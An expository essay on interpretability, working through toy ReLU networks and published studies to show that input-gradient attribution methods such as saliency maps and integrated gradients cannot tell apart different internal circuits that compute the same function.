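# Whether input-output gradients can distinguish different internal circuits

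## Networks, input gradients and circuits

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained neural network gives the outputs it gives. One of its older tools is the input gradient, which measures how strongly an output responds to a tiny change in each input value. Researchers often display it as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the most influential pixels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger branch of the field, study the weights and intermediate values inside a network and try to recover the procedure, or circuit, that leads from input to output. Both groups say they are explaining how a network "does it", so one kind of evidence is easily mistaken for the other. Whether an input gradient can show which of several possible circuits a network contains is largely a mathematical question.

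### A network as a function

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. For an image classifier, the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is one score per class, such as "dog" or "fireboat". Layers of hidden units lie between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. This function is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network uses this function in all its hidden units.

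Here is a very small one, Network A:

Network A(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Network A has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit has weights 1 and −1, the second has −1 and 1, and the output adds the two hidden values. All biases are zero. For the input (3, 1), the first hidden value is ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, the second is ReLU(1 − 3) = 0, and the output is 2. For (1, 3), the hidden values swap and the output is again 2. When the inputs differ, one hidden value is the size of the difference and the other is zero, so the network computes the absolute difference |x1 − x2|.

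Network A is fully understood because its weights were simple enough to choose by hand. In a large network, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs fit the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

### Input gradients and the maps made from them

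The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of one network output with respect to each input value, taken at one input. For Network A at (3, 1), raising x1 to 3.1 increases the output from 2 to 2.1, while raising x2 to 1.1 instead decreases it from 2 to 1.9. The gradient is therefore (1, −1). It is the same wherever x1 is larger than x2, and it is (−1, 1) wherever x2 is larger. The gradient does not exist where x1 = x2, because the function has a crease there, though software usually returns a conventional value.

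In practice, programs compute the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule one layer at a time, starting from the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gradient as a sum over paths. A path runs from an input value through particular hidden units to the output, and it contributes the product of its weights and the derivatives of its ReLUs. A ReLU's derivative is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The gradient with respect to an input value is the sum of the contributions of all paths that start there. Network A has four paths. At (3, 1) the second hidden unit is off, so the two paths through it contribute 0. The paths from x1 and x2 through the first unit contribute 1 and −1, so the gradient is again (1, −1).

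Before the boom in deep learning, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using gradients to explain a classifier's individual decisions. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, they used the gradient of the class probability to identify which features of an input had most influenced its classification. When a classifier returned only a label, they fitted a second model of a different type to reproduce the labels and took that model's gradient. They applied this to a nearest-neighbour classifier of iris flowers and found that petal length and width were the most important features. One species differed from *Iris versicolor* by its smaller petals, another by its larger ones. The second model did not need to reach its labels the way the original did, but this hardly mattered for finding which features of the flowers were important.

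*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) brought the technique to deep image classifiers, using it to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score of a given class. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the entries of the input gradient. The paper's saliency map gives each pixel the absolute value of its entry, or the largest of its three absolute values if the image is in colour. Computing the map takes only one backward pass through the network.

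They then used each map to estimate where the object was, drew a box around it, and entered the boxes in a 2013 object-localisation contest. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on class labels, without any boxes. So the classifier's gradients contained usable information about which part of a picture mattered.

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, which is different from how much each input contributes. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more in the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000.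 The method called gradient times input produces these two figures by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the corresponding input value. According to Ancona and colleagues, it was originally meant to make attribution maps sharper.

Both scores depend on the gradient at a single point, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but all of the climb is over by x = 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, the gradient is zero, and x gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

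IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here F is the network's output and i indexes the input values. The user chooses the baseline x′ to represent the absence of a signal, such as an all-black image. In the flat example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Its average is ½, so the score is 2 · ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

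The methods give Network A the following scores at the input (3, 1):

| Method | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Saliency map (absolute value of the gradient) | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, x2 scores zero because its input and baseline values are the same. The rows divide the credit differently, but the only information about Network A used in any of them is the gradients of the function |x1 − x2|. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a merit, call it implementation invariance, and require it of every attribution method.

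### Circuits

A circuit is a set of internal parts of a network that produce some behaviour, together with the connections between them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), where this usage originates, defines a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of the network. Its nodes are features, meaning quantities the network computes from its input, and its edges are the weights that connect them. The paper's examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One unit in a middle layer has high values for cars. Its incoming weights connect it to units for windows at the top of the patch of image it covers, and to units for wheels at the bottom. These units and the weights between them form a circuit for detecting cars, which one can identify by inspecting the weights.

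Such a claim can be tested. Olah and colleagues argue that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. They also report a more demanding test on a family of units that detect curves. They set all the weights of a replacement by hand, using only their account of how those units work, and the replacement behaved much like the original.

A circuit can be described in more than one way, and Network A is small enough to show three. The first description is the weights already listed: (1, −1) and (−1, 1) into the hidden units, then 1 and 1 into the output. The second is in terms of single units. One hidden unit measures how far x1 exceeds x2, the other measures how far x2 exceeds x1, and the output adds them. The third uses combinations of units. Subtracting the second hidden value from the first always gives the signed difference x1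 − x2, which no single unit holds. This difference is 2 at the input (3, 1) and −2 at (1, 3).

This last option matters little in a network of two units, but researchers often need it in large networks, because single units can be hard to interpret. For example, one unit of InceptionV1 has high values for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore look for directions (weighted combinations of the units in a layer) that each correspond to one recognisable thing. They now usually find these directions by training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to represent a layer's values using a few active features from a very large set. These learned features are the nodes of attribution graphs, a recent form of circuit diagram. Under Barez and colleagues' definition of a circuit, a node can be either a whole component of the network or a feature.

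Two people can correctly describe the same network with different graphs, so the claim that a method "recovers the circuit" is incomplete until it is clear whether the circuit consists of weights, units or learned features.

### Two questions about "the mechanism"

Someone who asks how a classifier recognizes a cow in a photograph of a meadow may want to know whether it relies on the animal or on the grass. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) formally define mechanistic similarity in terms of which parts of the input a model relies on. They treat an image as the product of separate attributes, such as shape and background, and call two models mechanistically similar if changes to the same attributes leave the performance of both unharmed. To produce models that differ in this respect, they took a standard set of small photographs and added to each a small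 box whose position indicated the class. They trained one network on the pictures with boxes and another on the pictures without. When they moved the boxes at random, the first network's accuracy dropped sharply and the second's stayed the same. The two networks therefore use different mechanisms under this definition, and showing this did not require examining their hidden units.

A person may also want to know what internal steps the network takes to reach the label. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 handles dog heads with two mirrored sets of units, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other over several layers, and later units respond to heads facing either way. They had half expected a cruder design, in which a unit responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Both designs rely on the dog's head but process it differently. Their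 outputs also differ slightly, because they would disagree about a picture of a scrambled dog. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a cleaner example from ordinary programming, where many different sorting algorithms turn the same list into the same sorted list. The absolute difference can also be computed in more than one way. Network A subtracts in both directions and discards the negative result, whereas a schoolchild would find the larger number and subtract the smaller one from it.

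*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) counts four current uses of the word "mechanistic", some of which describe a research community more than a method. The strictest use requires a causal account of a network's intermediate representations, which excludes studies that look only at inputs and outputs. According to the paper, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which then dominated work on image models. The separation did not last long, and circuit researchers now use gradient-based attribution again. Recent surveys still make the original distinction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) says that older methods were used to find which parts of the input influenced the output, while mechanistic methods are used to find the algorithm the model implements.

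The inventors of gradient methods wanted to learn how a network relies on its input. Baehrens and colleagues looked for influential features, Simonyan and colleagues looked for influential pixels, and Sundararajan and colleagues describe the purpose of all these methods as understanding a network's "input-output behavior". Even for that purpose, a plain gradient is limited because it measures the effect of a very small change to the pixels. Lubana and colleagues moved an entire box, and the flat function above shows how much the effects of small and large changes can differ.

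The same gradients could plausibly also reveal the internal steps, because backpropagation passes through every layer on its way to the input, and the sum over paths contains the weights and the on-off state of every hidden unit. How much they reveal depends on how much of that information remains after the summation.

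## The argument that gradients cannot see inside

The argument against reading a circuit off a saliency map takes only a few steps:

1. A saliency map for an input x uses the gradient of the network's function at x, and no other fact about the network.
2. The function's values at x and at inputs very close to x settle what that gradient is.
3. Two networks with different circuits can have equal values at x and at every input close to it.
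4. So two networks with different circuits can have the same saliency map for x, and the map cannot show which of the two circuits is present.

Premise 1 holds even though backpropagation uses every weight in the network, because backpropagation is only an efficient way to calculate the gradient. Someone who could see only the network's inputs and outputs could get the same numbers, up to rounding, by raising each input value slightly and dividing the change in the output by the size of the increase. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this would take 150,529 runs of the network instead of one forward and one backward pass.

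### Equal outputs nearby mean equal gradients

Premise 2 follows from the definition of a derivative. Let F and G be the functions that two networks compute, and suppose F(z) = G(z) for every input z within some distance r of x. The distance can be tiny, as long as it is not zero. The partial derivative of F with respect to the input value x_i is

∂F/∂x_i (x) = lim_{h→0} [F(x + h·e_i) − F(x)] / h

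where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Once h is smaller than r, both values in the numerator are the same for G as for F. The two fractions are then equal, and so are their limits. If one limit does not exist, neither does the other. The proof never mentions layers, units or weights, so it also holds for two networks of different depth.

The same reasoning extends to higher derivatives. F and G have equal gradients at every point less than r away from x, so differentiating those gradients gives equal second derivatives, and so on.

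Where a function has no gradient, software still returns a value, and that value can depend on how the function is computed internally. In *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, Bolte and Pauwels (2020) wrote the function ReLU(t) in three ways, one of them as ReLU(−t) + t, and used TensorFlow to compute the derivative at t = 0. The results were 0, 1 and ½. They differ because the software differentiates a formula step by step and takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, a convention that PyTorch shares according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021). This exception is small, because Bolte and Pauwels also prove that the software returns the true gradient at almost every input.

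### What the sum over paths leaves out

Network B computes the absolute difference of two inputs by a different procedure from Network A's:

Network B(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)

Network B has three hidden units. One measures how far x1 exceeds x2, as in Network A, and the other two hold x1 and x2 when these are positive. As long as neither input is negative, the last two terms add up to x2 − x1. If x2 is larger, the first term is zero and the total is x2 − x1. If x1 is larger, the first term adds 2(x1 − x2) and the total is x1 − x2. The two networks are therefore functionally equivalent when both inputs are zero or more, though they can differ when an input is negative (at (−1, 0), Network A gives 1 and Network B gives 0). Premise 3 requires only that the point (3, 1) lie well inside the region where they are equivalent, and it does.

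The difference between the two networks disappears in the sum over paths, which Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, write as

∂(output)/∂x_i = Σ_{paths p from x_i to the output} Π_{steps j→k in p} ∂v_k/∂v_j

where v_j and v_k are the values at the two ends of a step. For the two networks the calculation runs as follows:

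| Input | Network | What the hidden units add to the output | Output | Paths from x1 | Paths from x2 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | A | 2, 0 | 2 | 1 + 0 | −1 + 0 | (1, −1) |
| (3, 1) | B | 4, −3, 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 | −2 + 1 | (1, −1) |
| (1, 3) | A | 0, 2 | 2 | 0 − 1 | 0 + 1 | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 3) | B | 0, −1, 3 | 2 | 0 − 1 | 0 + 1 | (−1, 1) |

At (3, 1), both networks output 2, but their hidden units behave differently. In Network A, a single active unit produces the 2, while Network B sums contributions of 4, −3 and 1. The path products also differ. In Network A, x1 has one active path with a product of 1, while in Network B it has two, with products of 2 and −1. The gradient depends only on the sum of the path products for each input, and these sums are the same in both networks.

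At (1, 3), even the individual path products agree, but the paths run through different units. In Network A, both active paths pass through the unit that measures how far x2 exceeds x1. In Network B, each input has its own unit, and no active unit compares the two. A list of path products without the routes would not show this difference.

Gradient times input cannot separate the networks either, since it multiplies equal gradients by equal inputs. At (3, 1), both networks get (3, −1). Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) also gives them the same scores. Every point on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), except the start, has x1 larger than x2 and both positive, so the gradient there is (1, −1) in both networks, and the scores are again 3 · 1 = 3 and 1 · (−1) = −1. At (1, 3), both methods give both networks (−1, 3).

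In a larger network, the sum loses far more information. With 100 inputs, three fully connected hidden layers of 100 units and one output, there are 100 million paths and 100 entries in the gradient, so each entry is the sum of a million products. Backpropagation adds up everything that arrives at each unit from later layers and passes on the total without listing the individual products, so the computation it needs grows only with the number of connections. Most networks have too many paths to list. Du and colleagues mention an earlier study that examined 40,000 paths in a language model with only two layers, and a follow-up on the larger model BERT that had to use an approximation.

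Du and colleagues describe the ordinary gradient as an aggregate that leaves out information such as whether a few paths dominate the rest. They change backpropagation so that each unit passes on the largest product instead of the sum, which gives the value of the strongest path with about the same amount of computation. At (3, 1), the strongest path from x1 has value 1 in Network A and 2 in Network B, so this statistic distinguishes them. However, it is no longer a derivative of the network's function, and someone who could only run the network could not compute it.

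### Rebuilding a network without changing its function

Finding Network B took some algebra. Other equivalent networks are easy to produce, starting from a network of any size.

One way is to split a hidden unit. In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) copy a unit with its incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights between the two copies, equally or in a proportion such as 0.9 to 0.1. The copies always hold the same value, so the next layer receives the same total as before. This works with any activation function. With ReLU, one can instead halve the incoming weights and bias of each copy and leave the outgoing weights unchanged, because ReLU(z/2) is half of ReLU(z).

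Another way to change a network's internals without changing its output is to add a pair of units that cancel. The two units have identical incoming weights and biases, and outgoing weights of 5 and −5. Together they contribute their shared value times (5 − 5), which is zero for every input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same one-line proof for groups of any size. If the new units in Network A each computed ReLU(x1 + x2), they would both equal 4 at the input (3, 1) and add 20 and −20 to an output of 2.

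One can also add a whole layer without changing the function a network computes. Applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so each unit in a new ReLU layer can copy one unit of the layer below. *Net2Net* (2015) introduced this as a way to deepen a trained network and continue training from the function it already computes. No such copying layer exists for some activation functions, such as the logistic sigmoid.

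Engineers now use similar constructions on networks of realistic size. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) expanded a language model from 12 layers to 48, and from 253 million parameters to 857 million, by inserting blocks that initially contribute exactly zero. The expansion left the model's outputs on a held-out batch of text unchanged. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) added an attention head or a layer to small image transformers in much the same way and also measured no difference. Before any further training, the 12-layer and 48-layer language models have the same input gradients for every text.

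The constructions that add copies, cancelling pairs or idle layers can fairly be called padding, because removing the additions leaves the old circuit. Networks A and B differ by more than padding, since removing such additions does not turn one into the other. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) also analyses networks that differ by more than padding. These networks have one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, so the output is W2·W1·x for two weight matrices W1 and W2, and the gradient depends only on the product W2·W1. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 by Q·W1 and W2 by W2·Q⁻¹ leaves that product unchanged but stretches and rotates the hidden values. For a task about the places of items in a hierarchy, the paper presents weights that solve the task perfectly and whose hidden values form the shape of an elephant when plotted. Nearly arbitrary arrangements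 of the hidden values are possible even among solutions that compute exactly the same function.

The same paper found a limit to this freedom. If the network must also keep working when noise disturbs its weights, its hidden values have to reflect the structure of the task. Training may therefore favour some circuits over others that compute the same function. The argument requires only that different circuits *can* compute the same function. The proof does not show how often trained networks differ in this way, which is an empirical question.

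### Which methods the argument covers

The proof uses only the function's values, so it applies to any method that does the same. These methods include the ones already applied to Network A and, according to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, SmoothGrad and SHAP. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. SHAP switches input values from their baselines to their actual values and averages the effect of each switch over all possible orders. Methods that fit a simple model to the network's outputs around one input are also included. None of these methods can distinguish two networks whose outputs agree wherever the method samples them.

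Second derivatives reveal more about a function than gradients do, but they also cannot distinguish circuits that compute the same function. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a network whose output is high when exactly one of two switches is on. With both switches off as the baseline, integrated gradients assign the same scores to "both off" and "both on". The paper's second-order method, Integrated Hessians, separates the two cases because it finds a negative interaction between the switches when both are on. This interaction describes how the output depends on the inputs, so it is the same in every network that computes the same function.

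ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace every ReLU with a smooth curve called SoftPlus before they differentiate. Because this replacement happens inside the network, its effect on the output depends on which units the network contains. With the simplest version of the curve, log(1 + e^z), the output at (3, 1) becomes 2.25 for Network A and 2.52 for Network B, and the derivatives with respect to x1 become 0.76 and 0.81. Sharper versions of the curve shrink these gaps. So the method can distinguish A from B, but only because it first changes the units inside both networks.

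The argument does not apply to methods that use weights or hidden values directly, which can include gradients taken with respect to something other than the input. For example, the derivative of the output with respect to the first hidden unit is 1 in Network A and 2 in Network B. The gradients used in training, which are taken with respect to weights, also depend on the wiring. At (3, 1), the derivative of Network A's output with respect to the weight from x1 to the first hidden unit is 3. Splitting that unit 0.9 to 0.1 gives the two copies of the weight derivatives of 2.7 and 0.3, in line with a general rule that Sareen and colleagues prove. Some layer-wise attribution rules also give equivalent networks different maps. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) illustrates this by adding units that cancel.

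### Why blindness became an axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues call an attribution method implementation invariant if it gives identical attributions to any two functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs.

Their first reason for requiring it is that attribution means dividing the credit or blame for an output among the input features, and this definition doesn't refer to how the network is built. They took the idea from a branch of economics that studies how to divide the cost of a shared project among its participants. Economists in that field start with a cost function, which gives the total cost for any set of demands, so they don't consider what goes on inside it.

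They also had a practical worry that attributions could reflect accidents of training. A network often has more weights than its function requires, so two settings of the weights can give the same function, and training may arrive at either one depending on where it started. If the attributions differed between the two, a user would see a difference that had no bearing on any prediction. This worried them more because they had found no reliable way to test attributions by experiment. When an attribution looks wrong, the fault may lie with the network or with the method, and they hoped that axioms would at least rule out the method.

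Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had a further motive in an earlier paper, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). They thought a deep network's reasoning was spread over too many units to inspect the way one inspects a program written by a person, so they probed the network with altered inputs instead. A method that needs no knowledge of the internals is also easier for a beginner to use.

These are good reasons if the aim is to explain outputs in terms of inputs, but the axiom excludes exactly the information needed to find the circuit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify it on the grounds that attributions might otherwise carry information about things like the network's architecture, which is what someone looking for a circuit would want. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that, among other things, they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network."

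The axiom of implementation invariance is still in use, but the theorem they built on it had to be revised. They had argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind to satisfy a list of axioms. Others found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the result with different lists. That dispute is about which method to prefer among those that depend only on the function a network computes. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves implementation invariance for a new method that accounts for causal links between the inputs.

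### A test that works in one direction

Premise 2 implies that if two networks have different gradients for the same output at the same input, their functions must differ somewhere near that input. The networks must therefore differ in architecture, weights, or both. If their integrated gradients differ, the functions must differ somewhere near the line from the baseline to the input. The comparison is valid only if the method and its settings are the same for both networks, a condition that *Causal Integrated Gradients* states in its proof. Changing the baseline alone can change the scores.

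Even then, a difference in weights may not be an interesting difference in the circuit. Doubling both output weights of Network A doubles its gradient, but the network still subtracts in both directions and adds the results.

Two networks with equal gradient maps can have different circuits. If the maps are compared at only one input, even the functions can differ. For example, a network with no hidden units that computes x1 − x2 also has output 2 and gradient (1, −1) at (3, 1). A saliency map that discards the signs is consistent with still more functions, since x1 + x2 has the same map at that point.

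Suppose someone thinks Networks A and B are equally likely, and then sees the map for (3, 1). The odds stay even, because both networks were certain to give that map. Ten thousand more maps at other positive inputs would not change the odds either, setting aside the creases where the gradient does not exist. One might still favor Network A because it has fewer units, but that preference would rest on a belief about what training tends to produce.

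*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for experiments that involve chance. Suppose a claim about mechanism is true of one network and false of another, but in a given kind of experiment both produce data with exactly the same probabilities. Then a rule that wrongly asserts the claim at most 5% of the time will also assert it at most 5% of the time when it is true, however many trials one runs. The paper's example is a pair of small noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs follow the same probabilities at the moment the experimenter reads them. Input-output trials at that moment give no evidence about which network is which, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Networks A and B have no noise, so observing their hidden units once, at the input (3, 1),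 is enough to distinguish them, because only Network B has a hidden unit with the value 3.

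## What it takes for two networks to agree

The argument applies only to two networks that give equal outputs at some input and at every input close to it. Networks A and B meet this condition by design. Researchers usually know much less about a pair of trained networks, such as that both are about 90% accurate on the same test set, and this weaker agreement constrains their gradients less.

For classifiers, it also matters which outputs agree. The last layer usually computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Two classifiers can have equal probabilities but different logits. The table shows what each kind of agreement implies for a network with D input values, ignoring creases.

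| The two networks have equal | What must match | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for every input | All D components, at every input | Nothing |
| Outputs in a region around x | All D components, throughout the region | Gradients outside the region |
| Outputs on a d-dimensional surface through x | The d components along the surface | The other D − d components |
| Outputs on a finite test set | No component | All D components |
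| Class probabilities in a region around x | Gradients of the probabilities, and of the difference between any two logits | The gradient of each single logit |
| Predicted labels only | No component, away from the borders between classes | All D components |

Two networks that agree throughout a region can still disagree outside it. At (−1, −2), for example, the gradients of Networks A and B are (1, −1) and (2, −2). This difference has no practical effect if the inputs are pixel brightnesses, which are never negative.

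Two networks can have almost equal outputs but very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this by adding a fine ripple, ε·sin(m·x), to a classifier's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss changes by at most ε, but its slope can change by up to m·ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while its slope can change by 10.

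Two networks can agree on every label and still have very different gradients. A two-class classifier's label depends only on whether its score is above or below zero, so the score can vary in any way that doesn't change its sign. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for every such classifier, there is another that gives the same label to every input but has the gradients of an unrelated function, except very close to the boundary between the classes.

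### Network C

A finite test set can leave two quite different circuits with perfect scores. Here is a third small network:

Network C(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network C adds its inputs and, if the sum exceeds 1, subtracts twice the excess. For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) it gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, the same outputs as Network A. If the inputs are switches, with 1 meaning on, both networks output 1 only when exactly one switch is on. Network A does this by comparing the switches, and Network C does it by counting them and correcting any count above one.

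These four inputs constrain only average slopes, not the gradient at any single point. For instance, both outputs climb from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 0), so both must have an average slope of 1 along that line. At each of the four test inputs, at least one network has a crease, so it is easier to compare their gradients nearby, at (0.9, 0). Both networks output 0.9 there, but raising x2 to 0.05 lowers Network A's output to 0.85 and raises Network C's to 0.95. The gradients are (1, −1) for Network A and (1, 1) for Network C.

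So gradients do distinguish circuit A from circuit C. Someone who knew that a network was one of the two could identify it from one gradient, or by running it once at (0.9, 0.05), where the outputs differ.

Other maps don't show even this difference. A saliency map that takes absolute values gives (1, 1) for both networks at (0.9, 0) and at every point inside the unit square that is off the creases. At (0.9, 0), gradient times input and integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) each give (0.9, 0) for both networks, because x2 is zero.

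### Directions that real data never take

Networks A and C have equal outputs along all the edges of the square, not just at its corners. At (1, 0.3), for example, both give 0.7. The point (0.9, 0) lies on the bottom edge, where only x1 varies, so the first components of the two gradients must match there. The second components can differ, because they measure how the output changes as x2 moves the point off the edge.

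The same reasoning applies to real data. People who study image classifiers often assume that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Suppose this surface has d dimensions and the whole space has D. Two networks that agree on the surface have the same slopes in the d independent directions along it, because those slopes depend only on outputs at points of the surface. In the remaining D − d directions, every step leads away from the data, so the slopes can differ. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that classifiers with the same behaviour on the data can therefore have very different maps.

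The free directions probably far outnumber the others. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that a flat surface with 216 dimensions captures 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. If the photographs lay exactly on that surface, two networks that agreed on every possible photograph would have to match in only 7% of their gradient components. Real photographs do not lie exactly on a flat surface, so this figure is only a rough guide.

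Training does little to constrain the gradient in the free directions. Suppose Network A had a third input, x3, that is zero in every training example, like a corner pixel that is always black. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies, so the weights from x3 keep their random starting values. If the weight from x3 to the first hidden unit starts at 0.8 in one training run and at −0.3 in another, the gradients at (3, 1, 0) are (1, −1, 0.8) and (1, −1, −0.3), although both networks compare x1 with x2 in the same way.

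Melamed and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, where training adjusts only the weights into that layer. If the data lie on a flat surface, the part of the gradient that points off the surface is a leftover from the random starting weights. With high probability its length is at least

√( (k/m) · (D − d)/(2D) )

where m is the number of hidden units and k the number that are active at the input. The fewer directions the data occupy, the larger this leftover is.

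Anders and colleagues recommend estimating the data surface and keeping only the components of a map that run along it. This removes a meaningless difference in the example with x3, where both networks' maps become (1, −1, 0). But for Networks A and C at (0.9, 0), with the edges of the square as the data surface, both maps become (1, 0) and lose the only difference that distinguished the networks' circuits.

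### Equal probabilities from different logits

Softmax turns the logits f_1, f_2 and so on into probabilities by the formula

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 7 and 5. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number, which cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the added amount can be any function g(x) of the input, provided that every logit gets the same one. The gradient of each logit then changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything, while the probabilities stay the same for every input.

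The gradients of the probabilities also stay the same, as one can see from their formula:

∇p_i = p_i · ( ∇f_i − Σ_j p_j ∇f_j )

The bracket compares one logit's gradient with a weighted average over all classes, so adding ∇g to every logit's gradient leaves it unchanged. Saliency maps made from probabilities are therefore unaffected by ∇g. But Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, use logits because, by this formula, the probability's gradient approaches zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1, which would give a confident classifier a nearly blank map. The difference between two logits equals log(p_i/p_j), so it is also unaffected by g, and its gradient need not vanish when the classifier is confident.

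Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. They changed the network's logits without changing its probabilities. Heatmaps computed from the logits no longer marked the object in the picture, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. They also showed that further training would not undo such a change, because the loss depends only on the probabilities.

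The logit gradients of ordinary classifiers often highlight the object, which is puzzling if g has no effect on the training loss. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation that treats exp(f_i(x)) as proportional to the joint probability density of image x and class i. The softmax formula is then Bayes' rule for the probability of the class given the image. On this reading, every classifier contains an implicit model of what images look like, and if the classes are equally common, the gradient of a logit is the direction in which an image becomes more typical of that class. Adding g changes how likely each image is under the implicit model, but not the class probabilities for a given image. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to the extent that the implicit model resembles the real distribution of images.

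To test this, they trained an 18-layer network in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was ordinary training. The second added a penalty called score matching, which brings the implicit model closer to the data. The third added a penalty with the opposite effect, and the fourth penalized large gradients. They then generated images by starting from random inputs and following the gradient of a chosen class's logit uphill, and gave the images to a separately trained classifier.

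| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images that the separate classifier assigned to the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The quality of the maps followed the same broad pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average value and measured the remaining accuracy. The networks with score matching or a gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and the network with the opposite of score matching kept the least. In a second test, they used each of the four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's inputs. The ordinary network's own gradients were worse at finding pixels it could do without than those of the score-matched and gradient-penalised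 networks.

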